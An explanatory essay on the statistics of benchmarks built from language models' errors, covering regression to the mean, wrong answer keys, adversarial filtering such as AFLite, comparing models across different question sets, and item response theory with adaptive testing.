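Answering the questions cost far more for DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini than for the other models, because these two reason at length before choosing an option. For most of the others, nearly all the money went on writing questions. The eight searches cost about $345, including $239 for writing questions. A test set shared by all the models would need only one round of question writing, at about $30. Even so, Song and colleagues report that SEA's cost per error found was a ninth of AutoBencher's.

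They also tested other models on the sets, leaving out DeepSeek-R1 to save money. Most models did well on the sets built for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini but struggled with the one built for DeepSeek-V3, while o1-mini did badly on all of them. A model's score therefore depends heavily on which model's failures guided the search. Each set also covers only some of the target model's weaknesses, because the random starting paragraphs influence where the search goes.

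Related models tended to give similar answers, but the results of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had a correlation of 0.917 on the set made from GPT-4o's mistakes and only 0.423 on the set made from GPT-4o-mini's. Song and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have trained the smaller model to imitate the larger one. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4o-mini's set contains many questions that only the smaller model tends to get wrong.

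### The same questions on a second run

A model that gets a question wrong once won't necessarily get it wrong again. Take a pool of 1,000 questions. The model answers 700 of them correctly with a probability of 0.95 and the other 300 with a probability of 0.05, so its true accuracy on the pool is 68%. The evaluator asks every question once, keeps the ones the model got wrong, and asks those again. On average, this happens:

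| Questions | In the pool | Wrong on the first run | Of these, right on the second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually right | 700 | 35 | 33 |
| Usually wrong | 300 | 285 | 14 |
| All | 1,000 | 320 | about 48 (15%) |

The score on the selected questions rises from zero to 15%, although the model hasn't changed. Most of the rise comes from the 35 questions that the model normally gets right but happened to miss on the first run. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A developer who updates the model between the two runs could easily mistake the rise for an improvement in the model.

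A second model that is just as good as the first but has unrelated gaps would get about 68% of the same 320 questions right, because they are no harder for it than any others in the pool. The first model scores 15% on them.

Real models share some gaps. If each model still has 300 questions it usually gets wrong, and half of these are the same for both models, the second model scores about 53%. The unfair advantage shrinks as the models' gaps overlap more.

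A model's score on questions selected from its own errors therefore overstates its error rate on the full pool. The first model gets 32% of the pool wrong. It gets all of the selected questions wrong on the first run, because that is how they were selected, and 85% of them wrong on a second run. Readers can't work out the pool's error rate from the score on the selected questions alone. They also need to know how many questions the evaluator tried and how many runs it took to collect the errors.

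The number of runs also changes what the set contains. The next table applies three selection rules to the same model.

| Rule | Questions kept | Of these, usually right | Score on a new run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong on a single run | 320 | 35 | 15% |
| Wrong on all four runs | 244 | almost none | 5% |
| Wrong at least once in four runs | 430 | 130 | 32% |

An evaluator who wants to find stable weaknesses should include a question only if the model fails it several times. This drops some of the 300 hard questions, because the model occasionally gets one right by luck, but it also removes nearly all the questions the model missed by chance. An evaluator interested in reliability might keep every question the model failed at least once, because occasional mistakes matter too.

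These calculations assume that answers vary independently from run to run. As with the six-answer rule, repeating an identical prompt may reproduce the same mistake, so varying the wording also helps.

### Wrong answer keys

If the answer key for a question is wrong, a model that answers correctly appears to have made an error. A filter for errors keeps nearly all such questions while removing many of the sound ones, so wrong keys pile up in the set. Suppose that a share *k* of the pool has wrong keys and that the model gets a share *e* of the sound questions wrong. If the model never happens to match a wrong key, the share of wrong keys among its apparent errors is

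*k* ÷ (*k* + (1 − *k*) × *e*)

The better a model is, the more likely it is that one of its apparent errors is a mistake in the test. If 2% of the questions in the pool have wrong keys, the set for the model in the example, which gets 32% of sound questions wrong, would have 6% wrong keys. For a model that gets only 1% of sound questions wrong, the share would be 67%.

A test set made from a model's mistakes may include many questions whose answer keys are wrong. Liang Yue and Eric Vance found such errors in MMLU, an older multiple-choice test on which leading models score above 90%. They ran 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 of its questions, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). On 69 questions, several models agreed on an answer that differed from the key. The key was wrong for 63 of these, and the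 models' shared answer was correct in 61 cases. The 63 wrong keys make up just over 1% of the questions tested, but 91% of the disputed ones. The share would probably be lower among one model's errors, because a single model's error is weaker evidence of a wrong key than several models agreeing on another answer.

Humanity's Last Exam was especially exposed to this problem because its questions are hard to check and the filter required several models to fail. Suppose 5% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong answer key and no model happened to match it. Then 3,500 of the 13,000 questions that passed, or 27%, would be faulty. The 5% is invented, and contributors may have tried some questions more than once, but the calculation shows how many faulty questions the filter could have left for the expert reviewers to catch.

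In 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse found that published literature contradicted many of the biology and chemistry answers in Humanity's Last Exam. About 29% were incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The expert reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question, and the exam's rules didn't require them to check accuracy fully. FutureHouse has since released a smaller, vetted set of these questions.

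This happened even though the organisers had offered the public rewards for finding mistakes. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) explains that, before finalising the exam at 2,500 questions, they removed every error that participants correctly flagged. They also looked for questions that a model answered correctly with web search but not without it, and removed those whose answers were easy to find online.

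Two later checks found problems in other subjects. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions and found wrong or physically impossible reference answers in 16. In *HLE-Verified* (2026), Zhai, Wang and colleagues examined all 2,500 questions, using outside experts, repeated attempts by several models and a final decision by their own experts. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain.

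The uncertain group includes questions that Zhai and colleagues set aside because their subjects lack clear standards for checking an answer, so the results don't show that nearly three-quarters of the exam is faulty. The researchers also counted ambiguous wording and missing information as faults, so a repaired question did not necessarily have a wrong answer in the key.

The faults did affect scores, however. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original wording or answer had been wrong. Some of this increase may come from the checking procedure. Models' answers helped to identify suspicious questions and suggest repairs, which could have biased the new answer keys towards models' usual answers. Human experts made the final decisions, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

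Wrong keys also limit how high a model can score by answering correctly. If 29% of the keys in a subject are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores only 71%. A model can score higher only by giving wrong answers that match the key, for instance because it has seen the exam. This hardly mattered when scores were below 10%, but it matters a great deal now that scores are much closer to the limit.

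Test sets that a program builds from documents may have fewer wrong answers in their keys. Five students checked a random sample of 1,000 SEA questions against the Wikipedia paragraphs behind them and found that every answer was present and correct. The true share of faulty questions is therefore probably below 0.3%, and even if all of them counted as errors, they would make up less than 1% of the models' errors. But the students could read the paragraph while the models saw only the question, so a question that makes sense only to someone who has read the paragraph could pass this check and still be unfair.

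### Humanity's First Exam

Strong models can also fail easy questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) collected tasks that most people can do, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They wanted to know how consistently models get such tasks right. Current models can prove major theorems, but someone who wants to automate a routine job also needs to know that the model won't fail at an easy step.

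Kelly and colleagues at Google used errors that people had shared on social media to decide what kinds of task to include. They then wrote new questions and tried each one four times on five models: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They kept a question only if at least one model failed it at least once and reviewers found it simple to explain, solvable without special knowledge, and absurd for a leading model to get wrong. The finished exam has 544 prompts, grouped in families of four closely related ones.

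This filter is much weaker than that of Humanity's Last Exam. Suppose that all five models get a question right 97% of the time. The chance of at least one failure in 20 independent tries is

1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 46%

so almost half of such questions would get through. It is no surprise that leading models do well on an exam built in this way.

The five best of the 18 models tested got 96% to 98% of the prompts right on a single try. With repeated attempts, they solved every family of related prompts at least once. But when Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across attempts and related prompts, the five models' average fell to 85.8%, with a range of 80.5% to 92.4%. For the least consistent of the 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently was 80 percentage points.

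Some drop in score is unavoidable when a model must answer correctly on every try. A model that is right 97% of the time will get four independent answers in a row right only 89% of the time, even if no question is especially hard for it. The lower figure reflects the same small error rate, not a weakness that the single-try score missed, but it matters more to a user who needs every answer to be right.

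The results don't show how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues left out questions that all five models got right every time and favoured surprising failures. On an ordinary sample of easy questions, the same models would probably make fewer mistakes. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that the exam's makers are holding a three-week contest with $50,000 in prizes for people who find tasks that leading models still fail.

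### Faults worth fixing

A developer looking for errors to fix doesn't need a representative sample. Software engineers keep lists of bugs without estimating what share of all possible inputs would trigger them, and a list of a model's errors can serve the same purpose. A confirmed counting error is worth knowing about whether the model fails 1% of counting tasks or 20%.

Error sets can also show where failures cluster. In Humanity's First Exam, 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols. That suggests improving how models process images instead of just giving them more time to reason. The 73% also depends on how many visual tasks the test includes, but the number of visual tasks is a weaker explanation for why reasoning helped less on them.

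SEA found such patterns in factual knowledge. The failures of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and o1-mini were concentrated in culture and the arts, while Qwen2.5-72B had a separate group of failures in technology and applied science. When Song and colleagues had a language model summarise the errors in two of the clusters, it listed trouble with dates and chronology in both. Developers could use these findings to decide what training data to add, although training on the missed questions themselves would make them useless for a later test.

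Before acting on an apparent error, a developer should ask the question several more times in different words. This separates lasting weaknesses from chance mistakes, and it takes little work because the list is much shorter than the original pool. To find out whether an update has helped, the developer should rerun the old model on the selected questions alongside the new one. In the worked example, the old model would score 15% on the retest, so a new model that also scores 15% has not improved.

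The answer keys need checking too, starting with questions on which several strong models agree on an answer that differs from the key. But if the evaluator checks only the apparent errors, corrections can only raise the model's score, because wrong keys that the model happens to match will still count as correct answers. The evaluator should therefore also check a random sample of the answers marked right.

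An evaluator who wants an error rate can choose the questions without looking at models' failures. *HumanSightBench* (2026) does this for visual perception. Its makers first established that ordinary people could reliably solve the tasks, and only then used its 2,876 questions to find where models fail. A model's failures still don't show why it failed, but its score is an error rate for a kind of task that the makers defined in advance.

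## Comparing models that answered different questions

The main objection to tailored testing is that ranking models requires a common test. An evaluator can select questions using one model and then give the same set to every model, but the selection may have favoured some models over others. If the evaluator instead reapplies the selection rule to each model, there is no common test.

### AFLite and its 18 adversaries

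Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) ran the founding experiment on frozen sets in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They used AFLite, an existing algorithm that removes easy items from a dataset, with each of 18 models in turn as the selecting model, or adversary. The largest had about 1.5 billion parameters, and all of them needed fine-tuning for each task. Two of the four datasets, MNLI and SNLI, test whether a model can tell if one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The other two, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, are multiple-choice tests of common sense.

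For each adversary, the filter works as follows:

1. Fine-tune the adversary on a small part of the training data and use its internal numbers to turn every example into a vector.
2. Train 64 simple classifiers on random parts of the training data, using only these vectors.
3. Remove every test item that at least 75% of the classifiers answer correctly.
4. Remove the easiest training examples too, and repeat from step 2 until a round removes only a few.

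All 18 models were fine-tuned separately and then evaluated on every filtered test. Filtering with a stronger adversary left harder items. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test, but none scored above 45% on the items left by the strongest adversary, where guessing gives about 33%.

The models' ranking changed with the adversary on all four datasets. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, the better models still tended to rank higher, but on MNLI and SNLI strong adversaries scrambled the order. A model usually fell several places when it and the adversary were fine-tuned from the same base model, and none rose. The weakest models couldn't fall because they were already at the bottom.

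Phang and colleagues also offer a less troubling explanation for the unstable order. Harder items make every model guess more, which makes scores noisier. With 18 models between 35% and 45%, neighbours are only about 0.6 points apart on average. On a hypothetical test of 1,000 items, chance alone would typically move each score by about 1.5 points, enough to reshuffle most of the table. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) describes the same effect among models that grade other models' answers, where small differences produce large changes in rank when scores are close together. But noise should raise models in the middle of the table as often as it lowers them, so it can't explain why models only ever fell in rank on sets filtered with their own base model.

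Human annotators also disagreed more about the surviving items. Five annotators had labelled each MNLI item, and the majority's label became the answer key. Average agreement with that label was 88.5% on the full test and 73.2% on the items left by the strongest adversary. For an average that low, at least a third of the surviving items must have split the annotators three to two. Some of these items may be hard and others ambiguous or mislabelled, and the experiment doesn't separate these cases. Either way, much of the ranking depends on how often each model matches a three-to-two majority. Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more labels for such items and scoring models on how well they predict the full distribution of human labels.

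Test makers can look for this problem directly. *ARCH-B* (2026) screened 2,200 candidate questions with four models and treated those that all four missed as possibly invalid until a person had checked them. *BioEVAL* (2026) gave reviewers the 20 questions that the fewest models had answered correctly, mixed with 20 that all 21 models had answered correctly, without telling them which was which. This keeps reviewers from faulting a question just because models failed it.

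### Questions that people write against a model

Phang and colleagues ran a smaller test on two datasets whose writers had tried to fool particular models. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) introduced the first, ANLI, as a "moving target" that people could keep difficult by writing new rounds of examples. ANLI has the same kind of task as MNLI, and its first round was written to fool BERT-Large and the next two to fool RoBERTa-Large. The second dataset, AdversarialQA, contains questions about given passages, with a separate part written to fool each of three models.

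On ANLI's later rounds, most models scored at chance, and only the largest DeBERTa models did clearly better. RoBERTa-Large scored markedly below chance, as one would expect if the writers had collected its particular mistakes. AdversarialQA gave broadly similar results. The evidence is thin, because only two of the 18 models had served as targets, and Phang and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from it. They advise against using the target model's score to measure how hard a dataset is.

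### Different without being better

In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) had already argued against adversarial selection on principle. They hold that collecting a model's failures is neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful benchmark, because a new model can do well on such a set merely by making different mistakes. Samuel Bowman is also one of Phang's co-authors.

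In a hypothetical case, the adversary misses 100 of 1,000 items, and those 100 become the test. Model C also misses 100 of the 1,000, but only 10 of those are items the adversary missed, so it scores 90% on the test. Model D misses 50, all of which the adversary also missed, so it scores 50%. D is the better model, with 95% on the whole pool against C's 90%, but it scores 40 points lower on the test. A developer could exploit this by training a model on text that the adversary never saw, so that the two models share fewer mistakes.

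Bowman and Dahl's other complaint is about coverage. If the adversary has mastered a skill, the filter removes the items that test it, so a later model that lacks the skill isn't penalized. They would rather keep ordinary benchmarks and make them harder, larger and more carefully labelled. By their optimistic estimate, 500,000 examples with ten labels each would cost over $1 million. They do accept one adversarial format, an occasional competition that compares how hard it is to find valid questions that each system gets wrong. The models can face different questions in this format because each is scored on how hard it is to find those questions.

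### Tests on newer models

Some selection rules distort a ranking more than others. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a mild one. It started with 2,665 questions about everyday life in Taiwan and removed the 969 that all seven models in a pool answered correctly. This can't change the order within the pool, because each of the seven loses 969 correct answers.

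But the filter can help a model outside the pool. Before filtering, gemma-4-31B, which was in the pool, led Qwen3.8-27B, which was not, by 73.9% to 72.0%, or about 50 questions. Qwen had missed about 50 of the removed questions and gemma-4-31B had missed none, so afterwards both scored 59.0%. Qwen had caught up, although Huang and colleagues describe the tie as the ranking surviving. The advantage is small, and within the margin of error on a test of this size.

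Huang and colleagues also repeated the selection, leaving out one model at a time, and tested each model on the questions selected without it. They report that the ranking held everywhere, although in their results two models less than a point apart swap places and the rest of the order stays the same. Being in the pool lowered weak models' scores more than strong models'. Llama-3.3-70B scored 52.9% on the questions selected using the other models' answers. Including its own answers adds 191 questions that only it missed, and its score falls to 46.9%. For the strongest model, the same step lowers the score by less than a point.

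A strict selection rule distorts comparisons more. Apex, a set of 12 competition problems in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), contains only problems that every tested model failed, so all of those models start with a score of zero, however much they differ on other problems.

Some filters choose questions by something other than the score that the test reports. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, took 11,990 multiple-choice questions from Ukraine's examinations for judges and removed those that Claude Haiku 4.5 could often answer from the options alone, aiming for a test that nobody could do well on without reading the questions. The table gives accuracy for six of the 13 models. Guessing would give 25%.

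| Model | Kept items, question hidden | Kept items, question shown | Removed items, question shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 95.8% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 74.0% | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 25.7% | 66.8% | 84.5% |
| Nova Pro | 23.2% | 58.0% | 73.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (selecting model) | 20.4% | 57.5% | 80.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23.7% | 54.0% | 79.0% |

With the question hidden, the filter pushed Haiku's score below chance and below those of all the other models, while GPT-5.6 still answered half of the kept items correctly. The filter also lowered scores more for models that often picked the same options as Haiku. This correlation was 0.89 across 12 models, but only 0.58 without one model that answered "A" to nearly everything. A frozen set can therefore lower the scores of models that resemble the one used to select it.

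The filter hardly changed Haiku's rank on the ordinary exam, where the question is shown. Weighting the last two columns by the numbers of kept and removed items gives Haiku about 65% on the full exam, fourth among the 13 models. On the kept items it ranks fifth, half a point behind Nova Pro, a gap far too small to matter in a sample of 400. The filter mainly lowered Haiku's score at guessing from the options, the ability it had selected against.

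If an evaluator knows which direction the selection biases scores, a result in the opposite direction is still informative. OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) introduces a science benchmark. The company discarded some tasks that its internal models solved, and it expects the remaining tasks to be somewhat biased against those models. GPT-5.2 still came first on the olympiad part, with 77% to Gemini 3 Pro's 76%. The bias can't have produced that lead, but the lead is only one question out of 100. If GPT-5.2 had come second, nobody could have told whether the model or the selection was responsible.

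### A ranking that reverses

Reapplying the rule to each model removes the selecting model's special disadvantage, but the models then answer different questions. Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often two models abandon a fact they know when a user disagrees. If model A knows 900 items and model B knows 500 of those, A is tested on 400 items that B is not.

| Items | Model A's errors | Model B's errors |
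|---|---|---|
| The 500 that both know | 20 (4%) | 30 (6%) |
| The 400 that only A knows | 70 (17.5%) | not tested |
| Each model's own set | 90 of 900 (10%) | 30 of 500 (6%) |

On their own sets, B looks more reliable, with errors on 6% of the items against A's 10%. But on the 500 items that both models answered, A makes fewer errors. A's overall rate is an average of its rates on the two groups:

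(500 ÷ 900) × 4% + (400 ÷ 900) × 17.5% = 10%

B was not tested on the 400 extra items, so errors on them can't raise its error rate. If A gets more than 34 of those 400 wrong (8.5%), it ranks below B. A can therefore rank below B because A knows more, even if A does better on every shared item.

The example depends on two realistic conditions. First, the extra items must be harder, which is likely because they tend to be more obscure. Second, the stronger model must know most of what the weaker one knows. *AutoformBench* (2026) found a similar pattern among strong models, though it tested them on writing advanced mathematics in the proof-checking language Lean, not on recalling facts. In 30 of the 36 pairs among its nine models, the higher-scoring model solved at least 95% of the tasks that the lower-scoring one solved. Factual knowledge seems to follow this pattern less closely, judging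 by the overlap of known items among small models.

The 10% correctly describes what happens across everything A knows, and someone who will use A for obscure questions needs that figure. But it can't be compared with B's 6%.

### Scoring only what every model knows

The simplest correction is to compare the models only on the items they all know, as in the table's first row. This needs no statistical model, and the evaluator already has the data if every model's knowledge has been tested on the whole pool.

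However, the set of questions that every model can answer shrinks as more models are added. All nine models solved 129 of *AutoformBench*'s 341 tasks, so an evaluator who wanted to study how they behave on tasks they can all solve would have to discard the other 62%. Adding a model that knows little would shrink the set again and change every published score.

Using fewer items also makes the comparison less certain. If the error counts in the example came from a single test, A's two-point lead on 500 items would be about 1.5 times its standard error, the typical size of chance variation in the difference. The evaluator would need roughly twice as many shared items to be fairly confident that A is better.

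Comparing models two at a time keeps more items than comparing them all at once, since each pair needs only the items that both models know. But different pairs then use different questions, so A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A. A comparison restricted to common items also never tests what only the stronger model knows, where that model may be least reliable.

### Weighting by difficulty

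Evaluators can keep more of the data by sorting items into difficulty bands and giving each band the same weight for every model. Statisticians do the same with age groups when they compare death rates in countries with younger and older populations.

Suppose that B also knows 100 of the 400 harder items and errs on 25 of them. Its overall error rate is then 55 out of 600, or 9.2%, still slightly better than A's 10%. With A's mix of easier and harder items, B's rate becomes

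(500 ÷ 900) × 6% + (400 ÷ 900) × 25% = 14.4%

and A is ahead again. The correction assumes that B's 100 harder items are typical of the whole band. They may well be the easiest of it, since they are the ones B knows, and in that case 14.4% flatters B. In the original example, B has no items in the harder band at all, and no weighting can make up for that.

The evaluator also has to estimate how difficult each item is, usually from other models' answers. These estimates are stable for a test as a whole. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) recalculated them with each of 12 models left out in turn, and the correlation with the original estimates never fell below about 0.91. Estimates for single items can be much less stable. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) ran the same check with nine models. The typical item's estimate moved by about 0.1 on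 a scale where a shift of 1 changes a 50% chance of success to 73%, but in every category at least one item's estimate moved by more than 10.

One odd mistake by a strong model can greatly affect these weights. *RankLLM* (2026) rates a question as harder when competent models that seldom fail get it wrong. For one question, GPT-4o's failure alone accounted for a third of the estimated difficulty. In the same study, none of the 1,000 hardest questions got almost all of its difficulty from one family of related models.

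Item response theory replaces the bands with a continuous scale, which is how adaptive tests place different sets of questions on one scale.

### A matrix of models against sets

An evaluator can also test every model on every set and publish the whole table, with a row for each model and a column for each set. Models in the same column have answered the same questions, so a hard set affects all of them. The diagonal holds each model's score on its own set and shows how selecting questions for that model affected its score. Song and colleagues published part of such a table when they tested other models on the error sets from their Wikipedia search.

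A model's result on its own set is easy to misread without the whole table. *OenoBench* (2026) tested models on questions about wine that different companies' models had written. Anthropic's models scored 9 to 10 points higher on questions from their own family than on the rest, OpenAI's showed no difference, and Google's scored 6 to 10 points lower. The full table shows that Google's questions were harder for every company's models, so Google's lower scores don't show that its models write questions that expose their own weaknesses. Anthropic's questions were easier only for Anthropic's models.

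In this kind of test, the distortion may mostly affect the model that made the questions. *RankJudge* (2026), which tests how well models judge conversations, built its set once with GPT-5.5 and again with Claude Opus 4.7. The 19 models not used to build either version ranked in almost the same order both times. This result may not fully carry over to sets built from a model's errors, because the *RankJudge* sets consist of material that a model wrote. Still, a sensible way to compare two models is to use only the columns that belong to neither of them nor to closely related models.

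Filling the table for ten models with 1,000 items per set takes 100,000 answers, compared with 10,000 if each model takes only its own set. An eleventh model adds 21 cells. Smaller sets require fewer answers but make each cell less precise. In *MathDuels* (2026), each model writes 30 problems for the others. At an accuracy of 85%, a cell based on 30 problems has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, though averages over many cells are more precise.

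Gaps in the table also make models harder to compare. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) deleted results from a large collection of test scores, following the pattern of gaps in real score reports, and estimated each model's general ability from the rest. The deletions lowered the correlation between these estimates and scores on other tests from an already weak 0.23 to 0.08. Even a complete table may not give a single ranking, because test sets can rank the models differently, and someone then has to decide which sets matter most.

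### The case for repeatable shared benchmarks

Models are easier to compare on a shared benchmark because they all answer the same questions. An evaluator can compare two models question by question, and a new model needs only one run to be added to the comparison. Outsiders can repeat the test and check the questions. To do the same with tailored sets, they also need the question pool, the selection rule, the prompts and a record of each model's answers. They can't rebuild a model's set after its developer has withdrawn the model.

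*Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2025) makes this case for tests of false statements. Norman and colleagues call a test repeatable if developers can run it themselves while building a model. Otherwise, developers have to test their models on public leaderboards, where repeated attempts reward luck. They cite a 2015 contest in which one team submitted 200 models, more than all its competitors combined. They also argue that the questions, code and scores should be open, and they compare published error rates to the side effects listed on a medicine's label.

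They also want specialists involved from the start, because people outside a field don't know what to ask. Their evidence is a case study of only 64 questions on medicine and voting procedures. But the point about expertise applies to tailored sets too, since a selection rule can't add an important question that nobody put in the pool.

Shared benchmarks become too easy as models improve. Huang and colleagues designed their filtered set to produce scores of roughly 47% to 75%, but new models scored above that range within six weeks. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that average performance on MathArena, a collection of mathematics tests, rose from 45% to 84% in a year. MathArena's maintainers therefore keep replacing old tests and run the current ones on new models. They acknowledge that their proof-writing competitions, with 6 to 12 problems each, can track the field's progress but can't reliably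 rank models. Running every model on every test would cost too much, so they estimate the missing results statistically and, even with shared tests, end up comparing models that have answered different questions.

Evaluators should rank models on the shared benchmark by default, and an evaluator who uses another test set should show that the ranking stays the same after one of the corrections above. Selecting questions with a broad pool of models and a mild rule is a reasonable compromise, if the evaluator names the pool so that readers know which models it disadvantages.

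### When no ranking is needed

Many evaluations aren't meant to rank models. In *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) reviewed 257 papers published between 1981 and 2024 and concluded that the choice between typical and adversarial test items should depend on the purpose of the evaluation.

Ranking models isn't necessary for diagnosing one model's faults or for deciding whether a model is safe enough for a particular job. A company can make that decision by checking whether the model's error rate on the job is below a limit, without knowing any other model's rate. However, the test items have to represent the job.

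Researchers comparing two treatments of the same model don't need a common test for different models either. To test whether a misleading prompt makes models contradict facts they know, for example, they can give each model its own known items twice, once with the misleading prompt and once with a neutral one. The difference in errors is the prompt's effect on that model. If errors rise in all ten models tested, the effect is general, even though no two models answered the same items. The researchers still couldn't say which model the prompt misled most, because a model with a larger set of known items may again have had the harder test.

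## Adaptive testing and a common scale of ability

Examiners have long compared people who answered different questions. The GMAT, an admission test for business schools, gives harder questions to candidates who are doing well and easier ones to those who are struggling. Schools can still compare the scores directly because the scoring accounts for the difficulty of the questions. If the same method works for language models, an evaluator can rank them without giving them all the same questions.

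Adaptive testing uses item response theory (IRT) to choose each item based on the previous answers. IRT predicts the chance of a right answer from the test taker's ability and the item's properties. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Conclusion*, the last chapter of a textbook on AI measurement, traces this kind of measurement to a century of work in psychometrics and educational testing.

### The two-parameter model

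In the version that most studies of language models use, each item has a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*, and each model has an ability θ (theta). The chance of a right answer is

*P*(θ) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The item's discrimination determines how quickly that chance changes as ability rises above or falls below the difficulty. With a discrimination of 1.5, a model one unit above the item's difficulty has an 82% chance, and a model one unit below has an 18% chance. The scale has no natural zero, so evaluators usually place 0 near the average ability of the models they start with.

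An evaluator first takes a table of earlier models' right and wrong answers and finds the difficulties and discriminations that fit it best. To place a new model, the evaluator keeps these item properties fixed and looks for the ability that makes the new model's answers most likely. That is the θ at which

Σ *a* × (1 if right, 0 if wrong) = Σ *a* × *P*(θ)

where both sums run over the items the model answered. The left side is the model's actual score, with each item weighted by its discrimination. The right side is the average score of a model with ability θ. Hard items make the right side smaller at any given θ, so the same share of right answers leads to a higher ability on a harder set.

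Researchers usually also assume that abilities cluster around 0. This keeps the estimate finite when a model answers every question correctly, and pulls all estimates slightly towards 0.

### Choosing the next item

Fisher information measures how much an item adds to the estimate of ability:

*I*(θ) = *a*² × *P*(θ) × (1 − *P*(θ))

A model with ability 0 has a 0.5 chance of correctly answering an item of difficulty 0. If the item has a discrimination of 1.5, its information is 1.5² × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.56. For an item of difficulty 2 with the same discrimination, the chance is 0.047 and the information is only 0.10.

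The information from separate items adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. To reduce the standard error to 0.3, the evaluator needs about 20 items of difficulty 0 or about 110 of difficulty 2.

An adaptive test therefore works like this:

1. Start with an estimate of 0.
2. Ask the unused item with the most information at the current estimate.
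3. Estimate the ability again from all the answers so far.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the test reaches a fixed length or the standard error is small enough.

Suppose all items have a discrimination of 1.5 and the evaluator expects abilities to have a standard deviation of 1. The first item has a difficulty of 0. If the model answers it correctly, the estimate rises to 0.49, and the next item has a difficulty of about 0.5. A wrong answer then lowers the estimate to 0.13, while a right one raises it to 0.87.

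### Two models with the same score

Model A answers 20 items whose difficulties are spread evenly around −1, and model B answers 20 spread evenly around +1. Each gets ten right, so both score 50%. The formula gives A an ability of −1 and B an ability of +1. (The assumption that abilities cluster around 0 would pull these estimates to about −0.9 and +0.9.) On an item of difficulty 0, the formula gives A an 18% chance of answering correctly and B an 82% chance.

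A and B may have no items in common. The comparison still works because the earlier models answered items from both sets, which shows how much harder B's items are than A's. The comparison is therefore only as accurate as the item difficulties estimated from those answers.

*The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) simulated what happens without such a correction. Simple averages could rank models badly when many answers were missing and the items varied widely in difficulty, while IRT recovered the right order. But the simulation generated its answers from the two-parameter IRT model, so it shows only that IRT works when its assumptions are true.

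IRT's common scale answers the comparability objection for adaptive tests, but not for sets built from what a model knows or gets wrong. An adaptive test chooses each item using only the model's answers to earlier items. An evaluator who builds a set from a model's mistakes chooses each item because the model got it wrong. Such items are harder for this model than their general difficulty suggests, so the estimate of its ability will be too low. If the set contains only items the model knows, the estimate will be too high.

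### Fluid Benchmarking

Hofmann and colleagues tested adaptive selection on checkpoints, which are copies of a model that developers save during training and test to see whether it is improving. Early checkpoints are close to random and late ones may be very capable, so a single set of items is unlikely to suit them all.

The researchers used six benchmarks: ARC Challenge and MMLU for knowledge and reasoning, HellaSwag and WinoGrande for common sense, GSM8K for mathematics, and TruthfulQA. For each benchmark, they fitted the two-parameter model to the answers of 102 models from a public leaderboard. They then tested 61 to 94 checkpoints from each of six other models, which had 2.8 to 65 billion parameters. They left close relatives of these six models out of the fitting.

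The table compares Fluid Benchmarking with two simpler methods. Rank distance, the measure of validity, is how far a model's rank on one benchmark is from its rank by accuracy on another benchmark of the same skill. Fluctuation, the measure of variance, is the total of all the ups and downs between checkpoints relative to the net change over the whole run, so a curve that never falls scores about 1. Lower is better for both measures.

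| Items per benchmark | Measure | Accuracy on random items | Ability from random items | Ability from adaptive items (Fluid) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Rank distance | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| 10 | Fluctuation | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| 100 | Rank distance | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| 100 | Fluctuation | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
| 500 | Rank distance | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| 500 | Fluctuation | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

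Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the ability estimate improves validity and that adaptive selection reduces variance. With 100 items, the ability estimate accounts for about three-quarters of the improvement in rank distance, and adaptive selection accounts for about 85% of the drop in fluctuation. The division is less clear with ten items, because the ability estimate accounts for more than half of the improvement in both measures.

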